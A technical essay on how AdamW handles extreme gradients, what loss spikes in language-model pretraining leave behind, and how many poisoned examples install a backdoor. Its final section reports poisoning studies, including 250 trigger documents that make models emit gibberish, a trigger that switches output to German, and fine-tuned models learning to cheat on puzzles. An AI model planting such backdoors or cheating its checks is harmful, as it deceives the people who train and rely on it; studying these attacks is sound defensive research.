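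mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₖ − η mₖ/(√vₖ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the pull towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Common choices are 0.9 for β₁ and either 0.95 or 0.999 for β₂.

Suppose one weight receives a gradient G so large that all its other gradients are negligible. Ignore the earlier averages and also bias correction, which rescales both averages early in training. Then m is (1 − β₁)G and √v is √(1 − β₂) · G. The size of G cancels, and the weight moves by

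η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂).

This is 0.45 learning rates for β₂ = 0.95 and 3.2 for β₂ = 0.999, however large G is.

The weight keeps moving afterwards because m fades gradually. At each later step, m shrinks by a factor of β₁ and √v by a factor of √β₂, so each step is β₁/√β₂ times the one before. The steps add up to about 5.8 learning rates for β₂ = 0.95 and 32 for β₂ = 0.999. An ordinary gradient moves the weight by about one learning rate in total, also spread over many steps. The most extreme gradient possible therefore moves the weight about 5.8 or 32 times as far as an ordinary one. At the Bielik run's peak learning rate of 0.000025, 32 learning rates would be only 0.0008.

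Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problem*, derive a limit on a single step that holds for any sequence of gradients:

(1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)).

With β₁ = 0.9, this limits an AdamW step to 1.2 times the learning rate for β₂ = 0.95 and 7.3 times for β₂ = 0.999. A lone outlier can't reach this limit. Reaching it takes a long series of gradients in the same direction, each larger than the last by about 6% for β₂ = 0.95 and 11% for β₂ = 0.999.

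### A large gradient slows the weight down

The outlier also enters v, where it fades much more slowly than in m. Until it fades, AdamW divides every later gradient for that weight by an inflated number. The table shows both effects for a weight whose ordinary gradients have size 1, assuming v was 1 and m was 0 before the outlier.

| Size of the gradient | First step, β₂ = 0.95 | Later steps divided by | First step, β₂ = 0.999 | Later steps divided by |
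|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 22 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 224 | 3.2 | 32 |

With β₂ = 0.999, a gradient 10 times the ordinary size makes AdamW's first step almost 10 times the ordinary one. With β₂ = 0.95, AdamW caps the outlier's step more tightly and slows later steps more, but for a shorter time. After a gradient 1,000 times the ordinary size, the outlier's contribution to v falls to the ordinary level in about 210 steps for β₂ = 0.95 and 6,900 for β₂ = 0.999.

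For a weight still far from its best value, this delay can matter more than the outlier's push. If a steady gradient of size 1 were moving the weight by one learning rate per step, the slowdown at β₂ = 0.999 would reduce its movement by about 5,600 learning rates, whereas the outlier itself moved it by 32. At β₂ = 0.95, the figures are about 180 and 5.8. The delay would matter little for a weight already near its best value.

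Clipping can prevent the slowdown if the outlier is spread over the whole model, because v then receives only the clipped gradient. It does not help when the outlier is confined to a few thousand weights and stays below the clipping threshold.

### Two runs that differ in one gradient

These calculations treat one weight in isolation, but in a real network a small change in the weights also alters every later gradient. In August 2026, Liu and Li measured the combined effect in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*. They started two runs from the same weights and running averages and gave them different batch gradients at one step. They then trained both on identical batches, so any later difference in loss must come from the different gradients at that step.

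For small differences, they predict the change in loss h steps later with a response operator:

δF ≈ cᵀ Φ B ξ.

Here ξ is the difference between the two gradients. The matrix B turns ξ into immediate changes in the weights, m, and v. Φ carries those changes through the following updates, using one matrix per update. Each of these matrices depends on the curvature of the loss and the state of the optimizer. The term c converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in loss. It does not include the changes in m and v, because they affect the loss only by changing the weights.

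This explains why the effect can peak several steps after the gradient that caused it. With β₁ = 0.9, only a tenth of the gradient difference enters m at the first step, and it takes about seven steps for half of its total contribution to reach the weights. Liu and Li also prove, for a simplified version with one weight, that a difference can grow for several steps even if it must eventually die out.

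They tested the operator on three kinds of system:

- On artificial quadratic losses with 512 weights, they followed the runs for 32 steps, and the effect typically peaked around step 14.
- On two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, they followed the runs for 12 steps. The effect peaked around step 9 in the convolutional network and step 7 in the fully connected one.
- On Pythia language models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, they followed the runs for 8 steps, using encyclopedia articles, web pages and code.

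These windows were too short to show how long the difference lasts. In one extension to 128 steps on the quadratic losses, the part stored in v persisted longest, as the slow decay of v would suggest. In the classifiers, raising β₁ to 0.99 moved the peak to the last step measured, so the effect may still have been growing.

The gradient differences were also ordinary differences between batches. The operator becomes less accurate as these differences grow. In the language models, its typical error was about 4% when Liu and Li scaled the differences down to a sixteenth of their size, and 39% at full size. For an extreme gradient, the squared term in v would dominate, but the operator leaves it out.

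One of their checks shows how much AdamW's division by √v matters. For one gradient difference in each language model, they transferred the resulting change in m to the other run but left out the matching change in v. On the encyclopedia text, the loss then changed by as much as 50 in the smallest model, 9 in the middle one and 26 in the largest. When they transferred both changes, the loss changed by only about 0.01. The large changes probably occurred because some weights had received almost no gradient before, so their v was close to zero and even a modest m produced an enormous step.

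Liu and Li also tested whether the later batches determine how much a gradient matters. In the classifiers, they kept the gradient difference fixed and drew 32 alternative sequences of later batches. The ranking of the differences by their largest effect stayed much the same. The correlation between the ranking under one sequence and the average ranking was typically about 0.86. So over 12 steps, the size of the effect depended largely on the gradient and the state of the run when it arrived.

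### Optimizers that fix the size of every step

Sign-based optimizers cap the step more directly. SignSGD moves each weight by exactly one learning rate in the direction given by the sign of m. Lion does the same with a slightly different average, and also shrinks the weights towards zero. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and factors the running average of the gradient as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the separate directions. It then uses UVᵀ as the step, which sets every strength to 1.

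If the strengths are 1,000, 1 and 1, Muon takes an equally large step in all three directions. Clipping would shrink the step in the two ordinary directions as well as in the extreme one. None of these optimizers divides by a running estimate like v, so an outlier does not shrink later steps the way it does under AdamW.

An outlier can still determine the direction of many steps. Suppose a weight under SignSGD has a steady gradient of −1 and receives a single gradient of 1,000. With β = 0.9, m keeps the outlier's sign for about 44 steps, so the weight moves 44 learning rates in the wrong direction, compared with 32 under AdamW. But the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the outlier's size, so a gradient of a million would reverse about 109 steps.

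Capping steps can also send training in the wrong direction when the large gradients carry real information. Suppose nine batches in ten give a gradient of −1 and the tenth gives 19. The true gradient is their average, 1, but the signs average −0.8, so a method that used only the sign of each batch gradient would usually move the wrong way. Yu, Tao and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any true gradient, and that AdamW with β₁ = β₂ = 0 has the same problem. They present this as a warning about extreme cases, since larger batches and running averages can restore the right direction. Still, a cap on outliers can weaken the influence of rare examples for the same reason.

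### What theory guarantees under heavy tails

Convergence theorems say how quickly the average size of the true gradient falls over T steps. They usually describe heavy tails by a number p between 1 and 2 for which the average of |noise|^p is finite. Noise with tail index α satisfies this for every p below α. Under this assumption, no method that uses only noisy gradients can guarantee a rate better than

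T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)).

At p = 2, halving the gradient takes 16 times as many steps, and at p = 1.5 it takes 32 times as many. Clipped SGD can reach these rates, whereas plain SGD can diverge, but the proofs for clipped SGD generally require the developer to know p in advance.

Yu and colleagues proved that the sign-based optimizers SignSGD, Lion and Muon reach the same rate without clipping. The proof allows the noise to grow with the gradient, as it did in their nanoGPT measurements, but the settings it uses also depend on p. When they trained nanoGPT on C4, Lion reached the same loss 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon 1.32 times as fast. These speedups fit their theory but do not confirm it, because Lion and Muon differ from AdamW in other ways besides how they treat outliers.

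The guarantees for adaptive optimizers are weaker. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Liu, 2026) gives the first guarantee for AdaGrad, and it requires neither clipping nor knowledge of p. AdaGrad is an ancestor of Adam that divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors. AdaGrad-Norm is a variant that uses one step size for all the weights.

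| Method | Guaranteed rate | Extra steps needed to halve the gradient at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped SGD, SignSGD, Lion, Muon | T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)) | 32 times as many |
| AdaGrad-Norm, if the loss has an upper limit | T^(−(p−1)/(2p)) | 64 times as many |
| AdaGrad | T^(−(3p−4)/(4p)) | 4,096 times as many |

AdaGrad's guarantee gives no useful bound when p is 4/3 or less. Liu also proved that AdaGrad cannot match the best rate in general without advance knowledge of the problem. AdaGrad may still converge faster than the rate in the table, because Liu leaves open whether a sharper proof could improve the guarantee.

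AdamW has no entry. Liu left it for future work, and in June 2026 Yu, Tao and colleagues posed the open problem of whether AdamW matches the rate of sign-based methods when the noise may have infinite variance, or whether it fails in some case. They proved a partial result for β₁ = β₂, in which AdamW reaches the best rate if each weight's gradient is counted in proportion to how far AdamW currently moves that weight, measured in learning rates. But this proportion can shrink sharply after an outlier, so a large gradient could hardly count.

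They also constructed an example in which this happens. The loss falls steadily along a corridor, and most noisy gradients point the right way, but rare, very large ones point back. Each outlier inflates v, and the next arrives before v has fallen back. AdamW's steps stay so small that it fails to leave the corridor, whereas SignSGD would make progress because most of the signs are correct. The example requires averages with a very long memory and particular learning rates, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens with AdamW as developers use it.

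The theorems establish that the gradient becomes small on average. This can happen in any basin, so even a full proof would not show which minimum a run reaches.

### What is left of the single big jump

The principle of a single big jump depends on the largest term growing with the tail, but under AdamW that term has an upper limit. If N ordinary gradients are independent and average zero, together they move a weight by about √N learning rates, while the largest possible outlier moves it by 5.8 or 32 learning rates. The table compares the two.

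| Steps in the run | Movement from ordinary noise, in learning rates | Outlier's share, β₂ = 0.95 | Outlier's share, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 18% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2% | 10% |

A single gradient can dominate the accumulated noise in a weight in a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with β₂ = 0.999, but not in a long pretraining run, even if the gradient noise has infinite variance. The calculation assumes a constant learning rate and ignores the slowdown after an outlier, which would raise the outlier's share of the total noise by shrinking the noise that follows.

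Several outliers in the same direction can move a weight farther than one can, much as escaping a wide basin takes several jumps in Wang and Rhee's theorem. Under AdamW, each outlier adds less movement than the one before. If four equal outliers arrive far enough apart for m to return to its usual size, but too close together for v to do so, the four move the weight only about 2.8 times as far as one would.

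Another experiment suggests that individual steps matter little for average performance. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* trained a 130-million-parameter language model with RMSProp, which has no running average of gradients to carry a skipped update forward. At each step, the researchers randomly chose about half of the model's blocks of weights, skipped their updates, and doubled the updates to the other blocks. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.64 to 21.81. If the model had depended on a few irreplaceable updates, skipping about half of each one should have done harm. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't rule out effects on rare behaviours.

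The slowdown is the more plausible way for one extreme gradient to have a lasting effect under AdamW. Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end. If an outlier inflates v for the weights of a rare token shortly before that, the learning rate may get close to zero before those weights recover, and the model will have learned less about the token than it would have without the outlier. This effect would pass a removal test, but it would be limited to the weights where the outlier was large.

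## What loss spikes leave behind in the finished model

When Google trained the language model PaLM in 2022, its loss spiked repeatedly. The developers got past the spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around each one. When they replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, take this as a sign that bad training examples alone cannot explain loss spikes. The batches mattered only in combination with the model's weights and the optimizer's running averages at that point in training.

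Researchers have since found several ways for a run to get into such a state, some of which don't require unusual data. Loss spikes are the most visible rare events in training, but a spike can shape the finished model only if the developers keep the steps in which it happened and its effects last after the loss recovers.

### Steps that lengthen as gradients shrink

Under AdamW, an extreme gradient inflates v, the running average of squared gradients, which shortens later steps. After a stretch of small gradients, v can become so small that dividing by its square root makes the steps too long. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lengthening can cause a loss spike even on the loss f(w) = ½w², with one weight and no noise.

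Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate η below 2. Adam's effective learning rate is η/√v, which rises as the weight approaches the minimum, because the gradient shrinks and v shrinks with it. The steps become unstable once

η/√v > 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

which is 38 for the usual β₁ of 0.9. When Bai and colleagues trained with various learning rates, the loss spiked each time the ratio reached about 38.

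Once the steps overshoot, the gradient starts to grow. The growing gradient raises v and shortens the steps only once its square exceeds v. If the gradient has fallen to a hundredth of √v, it must first grow a hundredfold, and until then the steps keep lengthening. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the instability began at step 782 and v did not recover until about step 845. Over that time √v fell by about 0.5% per step, so the effective learning rate rose by about another 37%. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v kept up with the gradient, and the loss oscillated without spiking.

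AdamW still limits the size of each step during such a spike, but where the loss surface curves sharply, a step of ordinary size is enough to overshoot.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a Transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on artificial reasoning problems with β₂ = 0.999. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and for part of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, which is nearly equal to β₂, so new gradients contributed almost nothing. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. The researchers did not have enough compute to measure curvature in much larger models, and they expect the shape of the loss to play a part there too.

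### Rounding errors and rare tokens

Chen and colleagues distinguish fast spikes, after which the loss recovers, from slow spikes, which end in permanent failure. They call the slow ones time-bomb spikes because a run can look normal for most of its length before its loss begins to climb.

The slow kind comes from the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The gradient of this layer sums to zero across the vocabulary, so plain SGD does not change the average of the output weights. AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, so its updates do not sum to zero and the average logit can drift.

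The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but developers usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers, so logits of 300 and 300.7 both become 300, although the second token should be twice as likely as the first.

To test whether rounding causes the failures, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the last layer. Models that both stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Models with the standard mixture of 32-bit storage and 16-bit computation failed later, and models with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable in all five reruns. The logits grew in the 32-bit models too, so growth alone was not enough to cause failure. Three remedies prevented the failure in standard precision: penalizing large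 logits, re-centring the output weights after every step, and training the last layer by SGD with momentum. Because the drift builds up over much of the run, no single update is decisive.

Fast spikes look more like the effect of rare data. At the peak of one, the largest error on the validation text came after a passage ending in "Command", where the next token should have been "ery", as in "Commandery". The model gave an enormous logit to "ible", and the loss on that one token was 610. Guessing uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary would have given a loss of about 11. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7.

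Attempts to remove such tokens gave mixed evidence that they caused the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses eliminated the major spikes, but it also made the model learn less well overall. The researchers then tried skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restoring the optimizer's earlier state, but new spikes soon followed. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size, largely removed the fast spikes in all five reruns.

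The network's design and state therefore determined whether it was prone to loss spikes, and the batch affected when they occurred. This fits the PaLM replays. However, Chen and colleagues provoked both kinds of spike with unusually high learning rates, and they caution that spikes in normal training of larger models may work differently.

### Spikes traced to particular data

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, traced two loss spikes at the very start of training to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times. They then filtered out every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens. They do not describe rerunning the training with only those sequences removed, so it is unclear whether the same data would also have caused a spike later, when the model was in a different state.

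In the same run, the loss also dipped briefly 16 times in each phase of training, because some long documents contained identical stretches and the developers' sorting put these duplicates next to each other. Kojic and colleagues found no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in. A sudden change in the training loss can thus reflect how easy or hard the current batch is, without any lasting change in the model.

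In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) traced a training failure at step 2,058 to a single position in one sequence. The run used GDN-2, a network design for long texts that stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory and updates it at every token. When the researchers replayed the sequence that triggered the failure, the numbers in the memory kept growing until, at token 52,736, they were too large for the computer to represent.

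But two related designs processed the same sequence without trouble. In another replay, the researchers let GDN-2 write to its memory only for the first 64 tokens, and the values in it still grew. GDN-2's method of erasing old content caused this growth, because it can enlarge what remains. Three of eight pretraining runs with different data orders and starting weights failed. In one run that finished normally, a number in the memory reached 3 × 10³⁶, about 1% of the largest value the format can hold. The design put all the runs at risk, and the ones that failed seem to have done so by chance.

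### Spikes and rollbacks in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the most detailed record of spikes in large-scale training. It describes six open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. That model's pretraining took 450,000 steps in two phases, with about 34 million tokens per batch. Spikes occurred even though the optimizer, AdamW, had a fairly short memory for v (β₂ = 0.95) and gradients were clipped at 1.0.

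The team measured how far each step's loss yₜ lay above its recent level:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ)/(1.4826 · MADₜ).

Here mₜ is the median loss over a recent window covering 1% of the run, and MADₜ is the median distance from mₜ. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations are Gaussian. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. With independent Gaussian fluctuations, a run of 450,000 steps would most likely contain no episodes. Training the largest model produced 154 episodes on the path to the finished model and 222 more on branches that the team discarded.

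| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

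The same data can produce very different numbers of loss spikes in different networks. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but the smaller model had 226 spike episodes and the larger one had 33. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and they had 509 and 105 episodes, respectively. *K2-Horizon* does not report whether the paired models tended to spike at the same steps, which would show how much particular batches contributed.

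The learning-rate schedule may also matter. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout training, had 91% of its episodes in the first 40% of the run. The other models' learning rates stayed at their peak, and those models continued to spike until late in training. The team suggests that the constant rate explains the late spikes, but has not tested this.

Most of the spikes were short. Half of the episodes that the largest model kept from phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. Their median peak was about 17 on the z scale, and the highest was about 950. In a typical brief spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step and training continued as before. A much worse spike began at step 84,114, when the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted training from step 82,001, and the run then passed through the same steps without a spike.

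Large gradients predicted a spike only within the ten steps before it. In those steps, each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the gradient norm exceeded its usual level was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a spike in phase 1 and 1.8 times in phase 2. Large gradients 11 to 100 steps before a spike made no measurable difference to the odds. The late rise may already be part of the spike, so it does not show that an extreme gradient caused one.

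Clipping left the great majority of updates unchanged. It shortened the gradient on about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1 (at least 3,150 steps) and 0.5% in phase 2 (at least 1,200). Some of these steps must have occurred during the spikes, so the figures don't measure how often extreme gradients occurred without a spike.

### Replaying the same stretch

The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually responded to a spike by restarting from the latest checkpoint. It rolled the largest model back further than that 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The longest of these rollbacks went back 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

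Late in phase 1, the team in effect ran an unplanned replay experiment. Around step 199,555, a spike raised the loss from 0.9 to roughly 18, and the monitor returned the run to step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within the next few steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and the run passed the steps where it had spiked before without spiking again. Four later attempts that started from step 199,500 also passed them without a spike.

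The repeated spikes show that the state saved at step 199,500, together with the batches that followed, made a spike very likely. The replays were not exactly identical, since one of the six did not spike and the others spiked at slightly different steps. If the longer replay used the same batches, as seems likely, then those batches were not enough to cause a spike on their own, because a run that reached the same point in a slightly different state did not spike. The same was true in PaLM.

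But the loss soon spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520, where the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times. It got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. As in the batch-skipping experiment of Chen and colleagues, avoiding one spike did not remove the tendency to spike. *K2-Horizon* does not identify what was wrong with the weights, the optimizer or the batches in this stretch.

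These replays also affect what the 69% in the table means. Each replay that spikes at the same place adds one to the count, so the 184 discarded episodes of phase 1 include many repetitions of the same few events.

Discarding a branch removes its changes to the weights and the optimizer's averages, so the spikes in that branch could not directly affect the finished model. The remaining spikes are not all mild, however. The automatic monitor restarted the run only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. A spike of any height could therefore stay in the run if it was short enough, unless an engineer intervened.

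Later steps would have weakened some effects of these remaining spikes. At the start of phase 2, the team kept the weights but discarded the optimizer's averages, so no inflated or depleted v carried over from phase 1. After phase 2, it averaged the weights of four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart. This would have shrunk a disturbance present in only one checkpoint to a quarter of its size, but preserved a change that persisted through all four.

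### What remains after the loss recovers

Few developers have checked whether loss spikes do lasting damage. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BioMatrix*, checked this after training two existing language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on another 304 billion tokens of text, molecules and proteins. The loss spiked several times and recovered without intervention. They compared validation loss at checkpoints before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful deterioration, though they give no figures. They suspect that batches with large gradients caused the spikes, because the data were so varied, but they did not test this.

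The unchanged validation loss is reassuring about average performance, but it is weak evidence about rare inputs, because a new response to a backdoor trigger would barely change it. The result also compares two checkpoints from one run, rather than runs with and without the spike. If the model would otherwise have improved between those checkpoints, the spike could have done slight harm even though the loss was unchanged.

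*K2-Horizon* reports the opposite case, in which a model's abilities changed without a loss spike. After pretraining, the 3.7B model continued training on longer and more carefully selected texts. At the checkpoint 20,000 steps into this stage, its score had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the next checkpoint tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. The largest model had similar but smaller drops on two other benchmarks late in its training.

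The team does not explain these drops. They may be superficial, since a model that briefly adopts a different answer format can fail a benchmark without losing the underlying ability. But they show that training loss is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A search limited to the steps around loss spikes would have missed the largest temporary change the team reports in this model.

Bai and colleagues offer the best evidence that a spike can coincide with a lasting change in what a model has learned. They trained a Transformer to find marked items in sequences, with 1,800 training examples and 200 test examples, and compared the two losses before and after each spike. They found four patterns:

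- After a neutral spike, both losses went back to falling as before.
- After a benign spike, the test loss fell quickly, although the model had previously been overfitting, with a low training loss and a high test loss.
- After a malignant spike, the training loss kept falling but the test loss stopped improving.
- After a catastrophic spike, neither loss recovered.

The same instability preceded all four, so how a spike starts cannot be used to predict what it will leave behind. The researchers suggest that spikes may mark a move from one basin to another. If so, the move does not require heavy-tailed gradient noise, because they computed every gradient over all the training data.

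The experiment does not establish that the spikes caused the changes in test loss. Some models start to do well on new data long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. Chen and colleagues cite work on a pattern of abrupt, recoverable spikes that occurs mainly in such models. A benign spike could therefore be a cause of the improvement or a side effect of it. Researchers could test this by restarting training just before the spike and suppressing it. Bai and colleagues suppressed a spike in a different network by raising ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, to 0.1 as the spike began, but they did not report whether this changed what the network learned.

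None of these analyses tested whether a spike changed how often a model refused harmful requests, or whether it added or removed a backdoor. The K2 Team has released checkpoints from every stage of training, but it usually kept only one checkpoint per 5,000 steps for the long term. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints would therefore mix the effect of a spike with that of thousands of ordinary updates. Models also learn to refuse mostly in later fine-tuning, so researchers would have to fine-tune both checkpoints in the same way before comparing them.

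A rollback creates a better comparison, because only one of the two branches goes through the spike. But developers normally abandon that branch before anyone can see what model it would have produced. The K2 Team's discarded branch ran for only 433 steps after the spike at step 84,114, and its loss had not returned to normal when it ended.

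## Whether a few examples or updates can install or erase a behaviour

Unlike studies of loss spikes, which start from an event and look for a behaviour it might have changed, poisoning experiments start from a behaviour that the researchers choose. The researchers write the examples that teach it and vary how many the model sees and when, so they can count how many examples or updates the model needs to acquire the behaviour and to lose it again.

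### What each view predicts

Suppose a data set of M examples contains n poisoned ones, and a model trains on it once in batches of B. If noise averages out, the poisoned examples affect each update in proportion to their share, n/M. When each one's gradient has size s in the direction of the backdoor, and the learning rate is η, the M/B updates push the weights that way by a total of

η · (M/B) · (n/M) · s = ηns/B.

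M cancels, so what matters is the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Their distribution among the batches makes no difference either.

If rare examples change a model through many ordinary updates, their number should again matter more than their share of the training data. The number of updates that contain them should also matter, because the optimizer limits how far one update can move the model and the best direction changes as the model learns. Packing the poisoned examples into a few batches would then waste some of them.

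The jump view, by contrast, predicts that success rises gradually with the number of poisoned examples, and that runs with the same data often have different outcomes. If one lucky update can install the backdoor, each poisoned example has its own chance of doing so. With a 1.2% chance per example, 250 examples would succeed in about 95% of runs, and 100 examples in about 70%. Packing poisoned examples into the same batch should help, because a batch full of similar examples gives the largest possible push in one direction.

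### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of these predictions with their gibberish backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they repeated every setting with three random seeds. Each poisoned document was the start of an ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens.

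An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, enough to make the text visibly garbled. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, after they had been trained on similar numbers of those documents.

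Attacks with 250 documents succeeded, but every attack with only 100 failed. If each document had an independent chance of installing the behaviour, and 250 were almost always enough, then 100 should often be enough too. The sharp threshold therefore suggests that the model needs many exposures that build on one another.

The poison also worked when it was spread thinly through training. If batches held two million tokens each, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would make 130,000 batches, with a poisoned document about every 520 steps. In about four runs out of five, no two poisoned documents would share a batch. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the interval would be about 24 steps. The backdoor formed in both models, so the hundreds of clean updates between exposures in the largest model evidently did not undo the progress.

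The number could still be constant partly by coincidence, because larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the extra clean text they train on. The runs with half and double the data separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, but only for the smaller models.

Fine-tuning results are similar. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 runs on a tool-using model that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether a backdoor formed. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

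*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 2,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, and then trained the models further by trial and error. Models trained on a higher share of cheating solutions began cheating earlier, and the researchers concluded that small models need a higher concentration of bad examples. But the total was always 2,000, so the number of cheating examples rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered.

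The share of corrupted data does affect how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of ε, with a non-integer exponent. This is surprising because in a smooth model the weights move in proportion to ε and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that movement, so halving ε would cut the damage by 75%.

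The proposed explanation for the discrepancy is a model that combines heavy-tailed data with a form of clipping. If the data have tail index q, clipping at a threshold τ discards clean signal of order τ^(−(q−1)) and lets a poisoned fraction ε distort the result by about ετ. The two errors balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), and squaring the error at that threshold gives damage of order ε^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful. At q = 1.5, halving the poison cuts the damage by only 37%. The heavy tails that matter here are in the data, and the damage comes from the poison as a whole.

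### Packing the poison into fewer steps

The constant number of documents is strong evidence against a single lucky jump, but both of the other views predict it. A second experiment by Souly and colleagues comes closer to distinguishing between those two. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter language model, from halfway through its original run and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

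At a given density, the number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference to how many poisoned sequences the model needed. Density mattered more. A batch at 50% density contains five times as many poisoned sequences as one at 10%, but the model needed only slightly fewer poisoned steps, so it needed many more poisoned sequences in total. To illustrate with invented numbers, 20 steps at 10% density use about 2,000 poisoned sequences, while 15 steps at 50% use nearly 7,700.

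Based on this pattern, the researchers tentatively conjecture that learning the attack takes a certain number of sequential steps. "Sequential" must mean that each step starts from a model that earlier poisoned steps have already changed. It can't mean back to back, since the first experiment probably had hundreds of clean steps between exposures.

Two explanations for this are plausible. Five hundred similar sequences give nearly the same average gradient direction as one hundred, so the extra ones add little information. With an optimizer such as AdamW, a stronger gradient also doesn't produce a proportionally longer step. Neither explanation has been tested separately, and a dense batch might be more effective with plain SGD and no clipping.

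Whatever the reason, the result counts against the jump view. The batches with the highest share of poisoned sequences pulled the model most strongly towards the backdoor in a single update, but they had the least effect per poisoned sequence.

In the most extreme version, every sequence in the batch was poisoned. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate, whether they came after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 steps in the original run. The researchers used the same learning rate at all three points. A few updates can therefore install a behaviour, but these four contained 4,096 examples of it. If poisoned examples were rare, random sampling would essentially never produce such batches, although someone who controlled the order of the data could arrange them.

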